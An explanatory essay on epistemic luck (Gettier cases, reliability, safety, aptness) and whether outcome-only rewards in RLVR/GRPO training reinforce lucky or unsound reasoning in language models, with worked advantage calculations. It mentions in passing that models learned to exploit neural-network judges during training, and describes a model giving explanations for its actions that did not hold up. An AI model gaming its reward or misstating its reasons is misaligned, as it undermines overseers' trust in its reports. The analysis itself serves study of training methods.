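# Epistemic luck in AI training: should reward depend on how a correct answer was reached?

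## Lucky true beliefs and rewards for correct answers

Epistemic luck is any way in which a belief can be true by accident. The usual example is a stopped clock. In the version that *knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) retells, a clock stopped at 9:12 some time ago, and someone happens to look at it when the time is 9:12 again. The person correctly believes that it is 9:12, but few people would say that they know the time.

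Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, can also be right by luck. Developers now commonly train them on questions with known answers and reward every correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. A lucky answer therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded one. Philosophers have long asked what separates the two in people. The difference has practical consequences in training because models tend to repeat whatever was rewarded.

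The philosopher Bertrand Russell published the clock example in 1948. As Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, Russell wanted only to refute the view that knowledge is simply true belief, so he did not try to show that the person had good reason to trust the clock. But suppose the clock has just come back from a repairer, who assured the person that it was in perfect working order. The person is now fully entitled to the belief, and the belief is true, but it still does not seem like knowledge.

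With the repairer added, the story is a Gettier case, in which a belief is justified and true but is not knowledge, because its truth is accidental relative to its justification. These cases are named after the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. In his three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), he argued against a definition of knowledge that several philosophers of the time had proposed in some form. Under this definition, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

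In one of Gettier's two counterexamples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, so his conclusion is true. It is also justified if, as Gettier assumes, a person can be justified in believing something false, and justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Yet the conclusion is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, and he does not know how many he has.

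If Smith does not know, then justification, truth and belief together are not sufficient for knowledge, though all three may still be necessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* identifies two features in every such case: the justification is good but fallible, and some odd circumstance makes the belief true anyway. Almost all epistemologists accepted Gettier's conclusion that the old definition fails, but they have never agreed on a replacement.

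### How a model learns from correct answers

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. When developers first applied it to language models, the reward usually came from a second model trained to predict which responses people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the later shift to rewards from a fixed rule that scores the answer, with no preference model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The rule in that paper gives a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

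A round of RLVR starts with a question whose correct answer is known, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical solution. The model generates several responses, which differ because its words are sampled partly at random. Each response, including both reasoning and answer, is called a rollout. A checker, typically an ordinary computer program, compares each rollout's final answer with the known one and ignores the reasoning. The rollout gets a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, making rollouts like the rewarded ones more probable and rollouts like the others less probable. The next round starts with the adjusted model.

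*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The model had to put its answers to mathematics problems in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check them. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A further reward depended only on whether the reasoning was between the proper tags. R1-Zero's average accuracy on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

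DeepSeek deliberately chose that outcome reward, which depended only on the final answer and not on the quality of the reasoning. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using neural networks as judges on reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training. Outcome rewards have since become common enough that Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, call RLVR the standard recipe for teaching language models to reason.

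### The advantage, and a group of eight rollouts

A raw reward says little by itself. On an easy question nearly every rollout earns 1, and on a hard one hardly any does. The algorithm that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, therefore scores each rollout against the others for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. If a group of G rollouts earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

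Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes the rollout more or less probable, and its size determines how strong that effect is. With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update pushes the probability of a clever step and a blunder in the same direction. If all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

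Suppose the question is which of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6 equals 16/64, and the model produces these eight rollouts.

| Rollout | How it arrives at the answer | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | Strikes out the 6 that top and bottom share | 1/4 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | Picks an option with no working | 1/4 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | Picks an option with no working | 1/2 | 0 | −0.77 |
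| 5 | Picks an option with no working | 1/3 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 6 | Picks an option with no working | 1/6 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | Misreads 64 as 48, then divides correctly | 1/3 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 8 | Misreads 64 as 32, then divides correctly | 1/2 | 0 | −0.77 |

Three of the eight rollouts are right, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or 1.29. Wang and Basu's paper gives a shorter formula for the same value that depends only on the number of right rollouts, n⁺, and wrong rollouts, n⁻. Each right rollout gets √(n⁻/n⁺), which here is √(5/3).

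The valid division, the guess and the struck-out sixes receive identical credit, although striking out a shared digit is not a valid operation. On 13/39, it gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. A rollout that misreads one number but does the arithmetic correctly also receives the same penalty as a wrong guess. Had the lucky guess been the only correct rollout of the eight, its advantage would have been higher, at √7, or about 2.65. Wang and colleagues calculate that in groups of sixteen, a lone success gets 3.87, compared with 1 when half the rollouts are right.

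Changing the formula does not break the tie between the guess and the derivation, because their rewards are equal to begin with. Dr. GRPO, one of several later variants that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys, drops the division by the standard deviation, which would give the three correct rollouts 0.625 each. Wang and colleagues propose giving every correct rollout the same constant, however many others succeeded. This removes the extra weight on a lone lucky guess, but a guess and a derivation in the same group still get equal credit. *AudioRSI* (2026) raises the same problem for models that answer questions about sound recordings, where careful acoustic analysis earns the same reward as a lucky guess.

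The original GRPO formula averages the update over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a one-line guess has more weight in the update than each token in a long derivation with the same advantage.

### What the equal payment leaves open

Does this kind of reward teach a model unjustified habits, such as guessing or striking out digits? Should a correct answer receive less reward when the model had no good grounds for it?

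The table cannot settle the first of these, because it shows one group on one question, while a model applies a habit to thousands of questions. A blind guess among four options is wrong three times in four, and such differences in hit rate matter a great deal over a long run of training. How often a model is right for bad reasons also varies with the task. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports an experiment in which outcome rewards alone raised a model's share of correct answers on hard logic problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, while its reasoning still frequently contained invalid steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare when models solved mathematics problems, though they were frequent when models had to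 say which of two responses was better and why.

The explanation in that paper is that mathematics problems have many possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom lands on the right one, whereas a coin toss between two responses succeeds half the time. But guessing can sometimes work in mathematics too. In a widely used training set of about 7,500 problems, Wang and colleagues found that 24% have a whole number between −10 and 10 as their answer. On those problems, a random pick from that range is right 4.76% of the time. That is well below the 25% for a four-option question, but a model with a rough sense of the answer will do better than a random pick. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, hold that before this training, models often reach correct answers through inaccurate or incomplete reasoning.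 They still expect outcome rewards to favour sound reasoning on average, provided it leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

Rewarding the reasoning requires someone or something to judge it, and that judge can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises giving the answer most of the weight in any mixed reward, and warns that weighting the steps too heavily may reward plausible but false ones.

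### Lucky guesses and true Gettier cases

The concepts of belief and justification come from the study of people, and a language model may not believe anything in the sense that Smith does. Here, "belief" means the answer a system gives and acts on. This definition suits a study of outcome rewards because the checker marks the answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) instead looks for belief in a model's confidence in its own responses. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies words like "understanding" to any system whose outputs meet the functional tests for them, and leaves consciousness aside.

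Most lucky successes in training differ from Gettier's case, in which Smith reasons correctly from the president's word and his own count of the coins. The model that picked 1/4 with no working had no grounds for its answer, and the model that struck out the sixes had bad ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* counts both kinds of success as luck, and its first example is a correct guess on a multiple-choice test. Russell's clock, in its plain form without the repairer, is a closer parallel to these successes. Philosophers excluded lucky guesses from knowledge before Gettier by requiring justification. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, when Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is true belief, Socrates answers with the example of a jury that reaches the right verdict through a speaker's rhetoric or through hearsay. An outcome reward applies the standard that Theaetetus proposed.

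True Gettier cases can still arise in training. Suppose a model with a search engine is asked what year a certain bridge opened. It finds the bridge's entry in a well-edited reference work and gives the year listed there. In a rare mistake, the editors had copied that year from the entry for another bridge of the same name, but the two bridges happened to open in the same year. The model had good grounds for its answer, but the answer was correct by accident.

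The difference matters for any attempt to reward justification. A judge who read the reasoning would catch the struck-out sixes and the answer without working. The same judge would find no fault in the bridge answer, and a developer probably shouldn't want one found, because consulting well-edited reference works is a habit worth strengthening. Developers should worry instead about luck that comes from a bad way of forming answers. Philosophers' tests for this include reliability (how often a method yields true beliefs) and safety (whether a belief formed in that way could easily have been false).

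Some successes fall between Smith's and the guesser's. Chacón Sartori had a language model tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. On one benchmark the model recommended vectorization, which makes a processor handle several numbers at once. Its stated reason was that this would reduce cache misses, which happen when data is missing from the processor's fast memory. Over ten attempts the program did get faster, by 1.3% at best, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so something else had produced the gain. Across the compiler experiments, 72% of the model's actions succeeded, but only 41% of its explanations held up. Chacón Sartori likens this to a Gettier case, and the comparison is fair for the first attempt, when the advice was good and the reason for it was respectable. Unlike Smith, a model that kept giving the same reason after several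 measurements had shown no change would be ignoring clear evidence.

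## What makes a true belief lucky

Luck can enter at several points on the way to a true belief, and some of it does not prevent knowledge. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) describes an employee who happens to walk past two senior colleagues discussing the budget, clearly hears that the firm will make cuts of 5 per cent this year, and believes it. He was lucky to be there, but he knows about the cuts. *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* (Collin, 2018) calls luck in getting the evidence evidential luck, and gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's DNA by chance. The damaging kind is veritic luck, where it is a matter of luck that the belief is true, given how the person formed it. The person who looked at the stopped clock had veritic luck.

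Both kinds of luck have analogues in training. Suppose only one rollout in sixteen gets a hard problem right. If it contains a valid derivation, the model was lucky to find the derivation, but the derivation did not lead to the right answer by luck. A developer will want to reinforce it. If the correct answer was a guess, the luck is veritic. A developer who wants to treat these two successes differently needs a standard for veritic luck. Philosophers have proposed four main candidates: reliability, sensitivity, safety and aptness.

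### Reliability

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that yields mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) motivates this with the case of Arthur, who justifiably believes two things from which a third follows logically. He comes to believe the third, but only because he hopes it is true, or because he reasons from the first two in a muddled way and happens to reach it. Either way his new belief is unjustified, although he had everything he needed to justify it. Wishful thinking and muddled reasoning often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it has to be well above one half.

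Even good reasoning can reach false conclusions from false premises, so Goldman used a conditional version of reliability for inference. A conclusion is justified if the premises were justified and the reasoning mostly leads from true premises to true conclusions. In the group of eight rollouts, the one that misread 64 as 48 and then divided correctly used a conditionally reliable process on a wrong input.

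The best-known problem case is Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman. His power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence for or against having it. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour held that Norman's belief is not justified, however good his record. A language model that answers correctly without showing its work is in a similar position. It may be guessing, or it may have a reliable ability that isn't visible in its written output, and a single answer is not enough to tell which.

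Goldman's proposal concerned justification, and knowledge seems to require more. The owner of the stopped clock used a reliable process, reading the time from a clock, but didn't know the time. Requiring the process to produce a higher share of true beliefs doesn't solve the problem. Pritchard imagines two women whose lottery tickets have both lost, where the odds against winning were a million to one. One hasn't heard the result but concludes from the odds that she has lost. The other doesn't know the odds but reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Only the newspaper reader seems to know that she has lost, even though a misprint is more likely than a winning ticket.

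### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition, published in 1981, explains the difference between the two women. A person knows p by a certain method only if she would not believe p by that method if p were false. Philosophers evaluate such statements using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Here they consider the world where p is false that is most similar to the actual world. If the newspaper reader's ticket had won, the paper would have printed her number and she would not have believed that she had lost. If the other woman's ticket had won, she would still have believed that she had lost, because the odds would have been the same.

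The words "by that method" are there because of another of Nozick's examples, which Collin retells. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because she has seen him.

Sensitivity excludes too much. In an example Pritchard takes from Ernest Sosa, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed, and a few moments later believes that the bag is in the basement. He seems to know this, but he would have believed it even if the bag had snagged on the way down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes another problem. On Nozick's account, I can know that I have hands, but I cannot know that I am not a handless brain in a vat, because if I were one, I would still believe that I wasn't.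 Nozick accepted this, so he had to deny that people always know what they can see follows from things they know.

Safety starts from the belief instead of from the falsehood of p. A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. With B(p) for "the person believes p" and □→ for "if the one were so, the other would be", the two conditions are:

Sensitivity: not-p □→ not-B(p)

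Safety, in Sosa's version of 1999: B(p) □→ p

Sensitivity and safety look like contrapositives of each other, but a counterfactual conditional does not imply its contrapositive. Perhaps Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone. It does not follow that Boris would still have missed it if Olga had not gone, since he may have stayed away to avoid her. Ernie's belief is insensitive, but it is safe because a bag could not easily have got stuck in a chute like that.

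Timothy Williamson's version of safety requires that the person could not easily have been wrong in any similar case. He does not offer it as a recipe, because he thinks deciding which cases are similar already involves judging who knows what. Pritchard requires a safe belief to be true in all the closest possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way, but allows it to be false in a few more distant ones. On his view luck comes in degrees, so someone a sniper's bullet misses by inches is luckier than someone it misses by several feet. Suppose two women correctly believe that their lottery tickets lost, one because she read the result in a newspaper and the other because the odds were against her. A different result needs only a few coloured balls to fall differently, while a misprinted result needs someone to type the wrong number and several careful copy-editors to miss it. The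 newspaper reader's belief can therefore be safer even if a misprint is more probable than a win, because closeness depends on how much would have to change rather than on probability.

It also means that closeness is partly a matter of judgement, and people's judgements conflict. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone drinking pure water next to a person who has just won a lottery. If that person had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into the glass. They think the drinker knows the water is pure, although the belief could easily have been false. If they are right, knowledge does not require safety. Pritchard replies that the drinker does not know, and that people who think otherwise are confusing the case with harmless luck like the employee's in the corridor. This diagnosis is reasonable, but it will only persuade readers who already doubt that the drinker knows.

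### Aptness, and luck in the surroundings

A belief can also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, without being knowledge. Pritchard's example is René, who predicts tomorrow's weather by tossing a coin, and a demon then arranges the weather to match. René's predictions are safe, but he deserves no credit for them, because his beliefs should respond to the facts and do not.

That credit is central to Sosa's later theory, in which knowledge is apt belief. A belief is apt if it is correct because the believer exercised a competence, which is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. René's coin tossing is not a competence. Gettier's Smith reasons competently, which explains why he holds his belief about the ten coins but not why the belief is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theory therefore depends heavily on what "because"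 means.

The fake barn case, which Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet, is a problem for aptness. Henry is driving through an area full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the one real barn and believes that it is a barn. His belief is correct because his eyesight is good, so it appears to be apt. But if he had looked at almost any other "barn" nearby, he would have been wrong. Sosa is willing to say that Henry knows it is a barn, but Pritchard, who requires both safety and ability for knowledge, says that he does not.

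Henry's luck comes from his surroundings, and a computer model can be lucky in the same way. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, suggests that generative AI could create a real version of fake-barn country by filling social media with fabricated photographs. People there could no longer know from a photograph alone that something had happened, even when the photograph was genuine. The source of the luck matters for training because an update changes how the model answers, not its surroundings. Henry needs to learn to look behind the façades if he is going to live there, but not if he is only passing through.

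### Sums that could not have been false

None of these examples involves mathematics, the subject in which developers most often use outcome rewards. Mathematical truths are necessary, meaning they hold in every possible world, which is a serious problem for the safety condition.

Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, illustrates the problem with a case from Pritchard. Someone types 12 × 13 into a calculator that, unknown to them, is broken and displays random numbers. It displays 156, and they believe it. The belief is obviously lucky, but it counts as safe because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, so there is no world in which they hold that belief and are wrong. Sensitivity doesn't help, because it can only be tested in worlds where the belief is false, and there are none. Nozick conceded that his sensitivity condition could not cover necessary truths. Roland and Cogburn, in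 *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, argued that safety also makes knowledge of necessary truths trivial.

On this version of safety, every correct answer to a mathematics problem is safe, including the guess of 1/4 and the struck-out sixes. Oddly, this means that RLVR with an outcome reward in mathematics would already reward only safe beliefs. Anyone who thinks the guess was lucky needs a different version of safety.

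Pritchard repairs this by considering any proposition the person could easily have come to believe in the same way, not just the one they do believe. Someone who settles sums by tossing a coin may arrive at 2 + 2 = 4, but could just as easily have arrived at 2 + 2 = 5. On this account, called method-relative safety, a belief is safe if the same method would also give true answers to similar questions. The random calculator fails this test because it might have displayed 157. Striking out shared digits also fails because it gives the wrong answer for 13/39.

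In *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, Ball (2016) proposes a narrower test, under which a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. Developers could easily estimate this by sampling many rollouts for one question. In the group of eight, the rollouts with no working all gave different answers, so the lucky guess fails the test. But a model that always struck out the sixes in 16/64 would answer 1/4 every time and pass. A developer has to change the question to catch a bad rule that happens to give the right answer.

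Critics have found counterexamples even to the broader repair. Collin imagines Gullible Joe, who believes whatever his toy fortune-telling ball tells him. The ball happens to state only necessary truths, and Joe does not know where it came from. His method never leads him to a false belief, but he does not seem to know the truths it gives him. A model that had memorised a correct answer key would be in something like Joe's position. So would a child who had learned the times tables from a good teacher, yet the child does know them. The difference seems to lie in where the answers came from, which method-relative safety leaves out. Collin proposes testing a belief against ways the world might be, as far as the person can tell, instead of ways it might have been.

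Zhao's objection uses a pair of cases. In one, Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for the British intelligence service MI6, whether it keeps human brains in vats. Novak wrongly thinks it does, though he is reliable on every other subject. To hide this, he lies and says it doesn't, which happens to be true. Roger's belief is lucky, but he could not easily have picked up a false belief about MI6 from Novak. To count Roger's belief as unsafe, one has to include a different false belief he could easily have formed, that Novak believes what he said.

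In the other case, a teacher privately believes in creationism but teaches evolution from reliable sources, and her school requires her to say she believes in evolution. Her pupils know what she has taught them, yet they could just as easily be wrong about what she believes. If that kind of error makes Roger's belief unsafe, it also makes the pupils' belief in what she taught them unsafe.

Roland and Cogburn (2024) argue in *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* that the repair still fails for necessary truths, and that neither adding an ability condition nor Pritchard's recent change from excluding luck to excluding risk helps. They end with the radical suggestion that the believing itself may be what has gone wrong in such cases, which would mean that safety has no special problem with necessary truths.

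These objections are serious if method-relative safety is meant to define luck, but less so if it is meant to test training methods. It still distinguishes valid division from guessing or striking out a digit, and most lucky successes in training are of those two simple kinds. Its more pressing weakness is that, in practice, someone has to decide which questions are similar.

### Which questions count as similar

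Reliability has the same weakness, which philosophers call the generality problem. In an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, a man looks out of his window one sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. The process he used can be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each description covers a different set of cases, and the share of true beliefs may differ from set to set, so it is unclear which share decides whether the man is justified.

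The struck-out sixes show how much a method's hit rate can depend on how the method is described. There are 360 fractions below 1 that have two nonzero digits on top and two underneath, with the last digit on top the same as the first digit underneath. Striking out the shared digit gives the right value for just four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The method therefore has a hit rate of about 1.1% if it is described as "striking out a shared digit", but 100% if it is described as "striking out the 6s in 16/64". If it is described as "simplifying a fraction", it is grouped with all the model's valid divisions, and its hit rate may be fairly high.

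James Beebe proposed choosing, among processes that solve the same kind of problem in the same way, the broadest class that no statistically relevant factor divides further. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that this either gives no definite result or makes reliability equivalent to truth. With the fractions, whether the trick works depends on the fraction, so one has to keep dividing the class until the four lucky fractions, with a hit rate of 100%, are separated from the other 356, with a hit rate of zero. Calling the method reliable on 16/64 then means only that its answer there is correct, which the outcome reward already measured.

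Other replies rely on psychology. Jack Lyons classifies a process by the algorithm the mind runs and the conditions that affect how it runs. Erik Olsson appeals to the descriptions people naturally choose, and some evidence suggests that people choose similar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how each character had got there. People tended to pick the same verbs, and their estimates of how reliable the characters were correlated with their judgements of whether the characters were justified. This is encouraging for everyday cases like the maple tree, but it gives little guidance about a language model, whose methods nobody can observe in that way.

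In machine learning, the problem becomes how to choose the test distribution, meaning which questions developers use to measure accuracy and how often each kind appears. A model's accuracy measures its reliability only on that distribution. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, the program may be reliable and its diagnoses safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the same program's correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS.

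Vandenburgh advises judging a model on the conditions it is expected to meet, not on every conceivable one. A person can know that an animal is a zebra even though a disguised mule could fool them. This advice works well for a program with one job in one hospital. But the developer of a general language model has only a rough idea of what users will ask, and so has more reason to test widely, for instance by changing the numbers and wording of familiar questions.

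### Can an accurate model give its users knowledge?

Vandenburgh also argues that accuracy is not enough to make a model trustworthy. In his view, trusting a model means accepting its output without looking further, which is appropriate only if the user is in a position to know that the output is correct. Even a user of a very accurate model may not be in that position. One of his examples is a Covid detector that relied partly on the empty space above patients' shoulders in their X-rays. Even if such a detector were usually right, its correct answers would depend on how the patient happened to be standing.

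In the stopped clock case, bad luck from outside interfered with a good method, consulting a clock, whereas the detector's luck is inside its method. Vandenburgh therefore finds a closer parallel in the Blue Bus case, in which a bus has caused a crash and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming the company would be right more often than not, but the figure gives no information about which bus was in this crash, and no court should stop its inquiries there. High accuracy can be just as uninformative. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that never reports it is right 98% of the time.

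According to Vandenburgh, philosophers who apply Goldman's view to computers reply that strange features inside a model matter only if they make it less reliable in practice. They doubt that anyone can interpret such models well enough to say that a feature is the wrong one, though errors are easy to count. They also want more than a good test score. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, for example, look for a history of successful use, robustness and the support of experts in the field.

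Much of this dispute is about which range of cases to count errors over. If the reliabilist includes patients who stand differently and hospitals with different machines, the detector will probably no longer score well, and both sides will reject it. They still disagree about methods that remain accurate over any realistic range without being connected to the facts of the individual case. Vandenburgh's position on these methods seems stronger for a patient or a defendant, who can reasonably ask for a decision based on their own case. The reliabilist's position seems stronger for a developer, who is choosing which habits to strengthen over many thousands of questions and cares mainly about how often each will succeed.

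Vandenburgh's argument concerns what users know. For *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, whether language models themselves can know anything. The most popular definition of knowledge among the philosophers, supported by 62%, was belief arising from intellectual virtue, which is close to Sosa's aptness. Justified true belief had 47% support. Only 11% of the philosophers said that language models know things now, while 54% said that they do not. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no. Reliability and safety were not among the five definitions offered, so the survey cannot show how much support they would have had. The results do suggest that most philosophers want a true answer to have the right kind of origin before it counts as knowledge.

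Fierro and colleagues adapt the virtue definition to language models by requiring that only truthfulness motivate the model's belief. They suggest looking inside models for signs that distinguish recalling a fact from guessing it. They also show that whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition chosen. Llama-3-8B, a small model, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The model did not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistent beliefs, but it did if knowledge instead requires a justification, because it could correctly explain the classification step by step.

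### When a false step does no harm

Reasoning from a falsehood, as Smith did, does not always make a true conclusion lucky. Azzouni (2024), in *Blur and Knowledge from Falsehood*, retells a case of Warfield's in which a speaker brings a hundred handouts to a talk, counts 51 people in the audience, and concludes that he has enough. There are in fact 52. His premise is false, but he knows that he has enough handouts, because no likely miscount would have changed the conclusion. Philosophers call this knowledge from falsehood.

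A model can do the same. Asked whether 17 × 23 is more than 300, it might calculate 381 instead of 391 and correctly answer yes. This is a flawed positive, a rollout with a correct answer and at least one invalid step. But the answer was not especially lucky, because an error of ten would leave the answer right on most similar questions. If the question had asked for the exact product, the same error would have made the answer wrong.

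Azzouni calls a method resilient if people can fumble it and still reach the truth with high reliability. He thinks this describes the way mathematicians work. Published proofs often contain errors, yet the profession credits their authors with the results, rather than the textbook writers who later tidy up the proofs. Formal derivations are not resilient. A language model's written reasoning is usually informal, so how much fumbling it can tolerate will depend on the model and the task.

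Some steps are irrelevant without being false. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an unrelated number y, which is also 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, so the program is always right. Someone inspecting it would find that y affects the calculation and might suspect that the program was using the wrong information, but its answers are safe.

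After Gettier, some philosophers tried to define a lucky true belief as one that rests on false grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests their proposals on variations of his other counterexample, in which Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has sold the car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith is right by luck. If Smith were instead sitting in a Barcelona café with Brown, he would still have the false belief about the Ford, but he would know that at least one of the two claims is true, because knowing where Brown is would be enough by itself.

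One could therefore object only to false grounds that the conclusion depends on. Brian Skyrms's example of Pete and the match shows that this test would miss some lucky beliefs. Pete knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit when struck, so he believes that the one in his hand will light. It is the first defective match the company has ever made, and friction would not have lit it, but a freak burst of radiation ignites it just as he strikes it. Everything Pete relied on was true, but he was right only by luck. A grader that deducted marks for every false step would penalise the speaker with the handouts and give Pete full marks.

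## Which habits a reward on the final answer reinforces

A lucky guess receives the same reward as a valid derivation, but guesses usually fail, so over thousands of rollouts guessing receives less reward than deriving the answer. Wen and colleagues formalized this observation in a theorem about GRPO that gives a condition under which outcome rewards strengthen sound reasoning.

### Why luck can average out

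Suppose that a share p of a model's rollouts on some question contain sound reasoning, which Wen and colleagues define as accurate and complete. Sound rollouts have a hit rate of a, and unsound rollouts have a hit rate of b. The mean reward is then:

m = pa + (1 − p)b

Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of the reward, s, is √(m(1 − m)). Sound rollouts earn a on average, which makes their expected advantage (a − m)/s. For unsound rollouts it is (b − m)/s. Substituting for m gives:

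Sound reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b)/s

Unsound reasoning: −p(a − b)/s

If a is greater than b, the first value is positive and the second is negative for any p between 0 and 1. Training then makes sound reasoning more common on average, even if it was rare at first.

With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the mean reward is 0.26 and s is about 0.44. Every right answer, including a lucky one, gets an advantage of about +1.69, and every wrong answer gets about −0.59. The expected advantage is about +1.46 for sound reasoning but −0.36 for unsound reasoning, because unsound reasoning reaches a right answer only one time in ten.

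The proof assumes a large group of rollouts that includes both right and wrong answers. It also assumes that a is greater than b, an assumption Wen and colleagues call the Logic Prior. They think it usually holds because a language model has already acquired a good deal of knowledge and logic in pretraining. The theorem covers only the questions used in training, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

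The size of a depends on what counts as sound reasoning. An error-free derivation nearly always ends in the right answer, so under Wen and colleagues' strict definition a should be close to 1. But a model can only attempt a derivation, and some attempts will contain slips, like the rollout that misread 64 as 48 and then divided correctly. If "sound reasoning" means the habit of attempting a proper derivation, a may be well below 1 on hard problems, and an unsound habit has a better chance of reaching the right answer more often.

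### When unsound reasoning is right nearly as often

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for checkers that make mistakes. The same algebra applies if we treat a correct answer as an imperfect test for sound reasoning, which sound rollouts pass with probability a and unsound rollouts with probability b. Sound reasoning becomes more common if a is greater than b and less common if a is smaller, and the size of the difference affects how fast this happens. By the paper's rough estimate, a difference of 0.5 doubles the training needed compared with a perfect test.

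The table keeps p at 0.2 and a at 0.9 and raises the hit rate of unsound reasoning.

| Situation | b | Advantage of sound reasoning | Advantage of unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing seldom works | 0.10 | +1.46 | −0.36 |
| Four options | 0.25 | +1.07 | −0.27 |
| Two options | 0.50 | +0.65 | −0.16 |
| Sound reasoning makes no difference | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsound reasoning works better | 0.95 | −0.17 | +0.04 |

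Multiple-choice questions and problems with small whole-number answers therefore weaken the preference for sound reasoning without reversing it. Random variation in an update can also overwhelm a weak preference more easily. Rad and colleagues note that this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

*ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from physics. A model comparing two pairs of magnets chose the correct option after wrongly assuming that two facing south poles attract each other. An outcome reward would have reinforced that rollout. Over many such questions, the mistake should lower the model's total reward, but with few options to choose from, the model will fairly often make it and still answer correctly.

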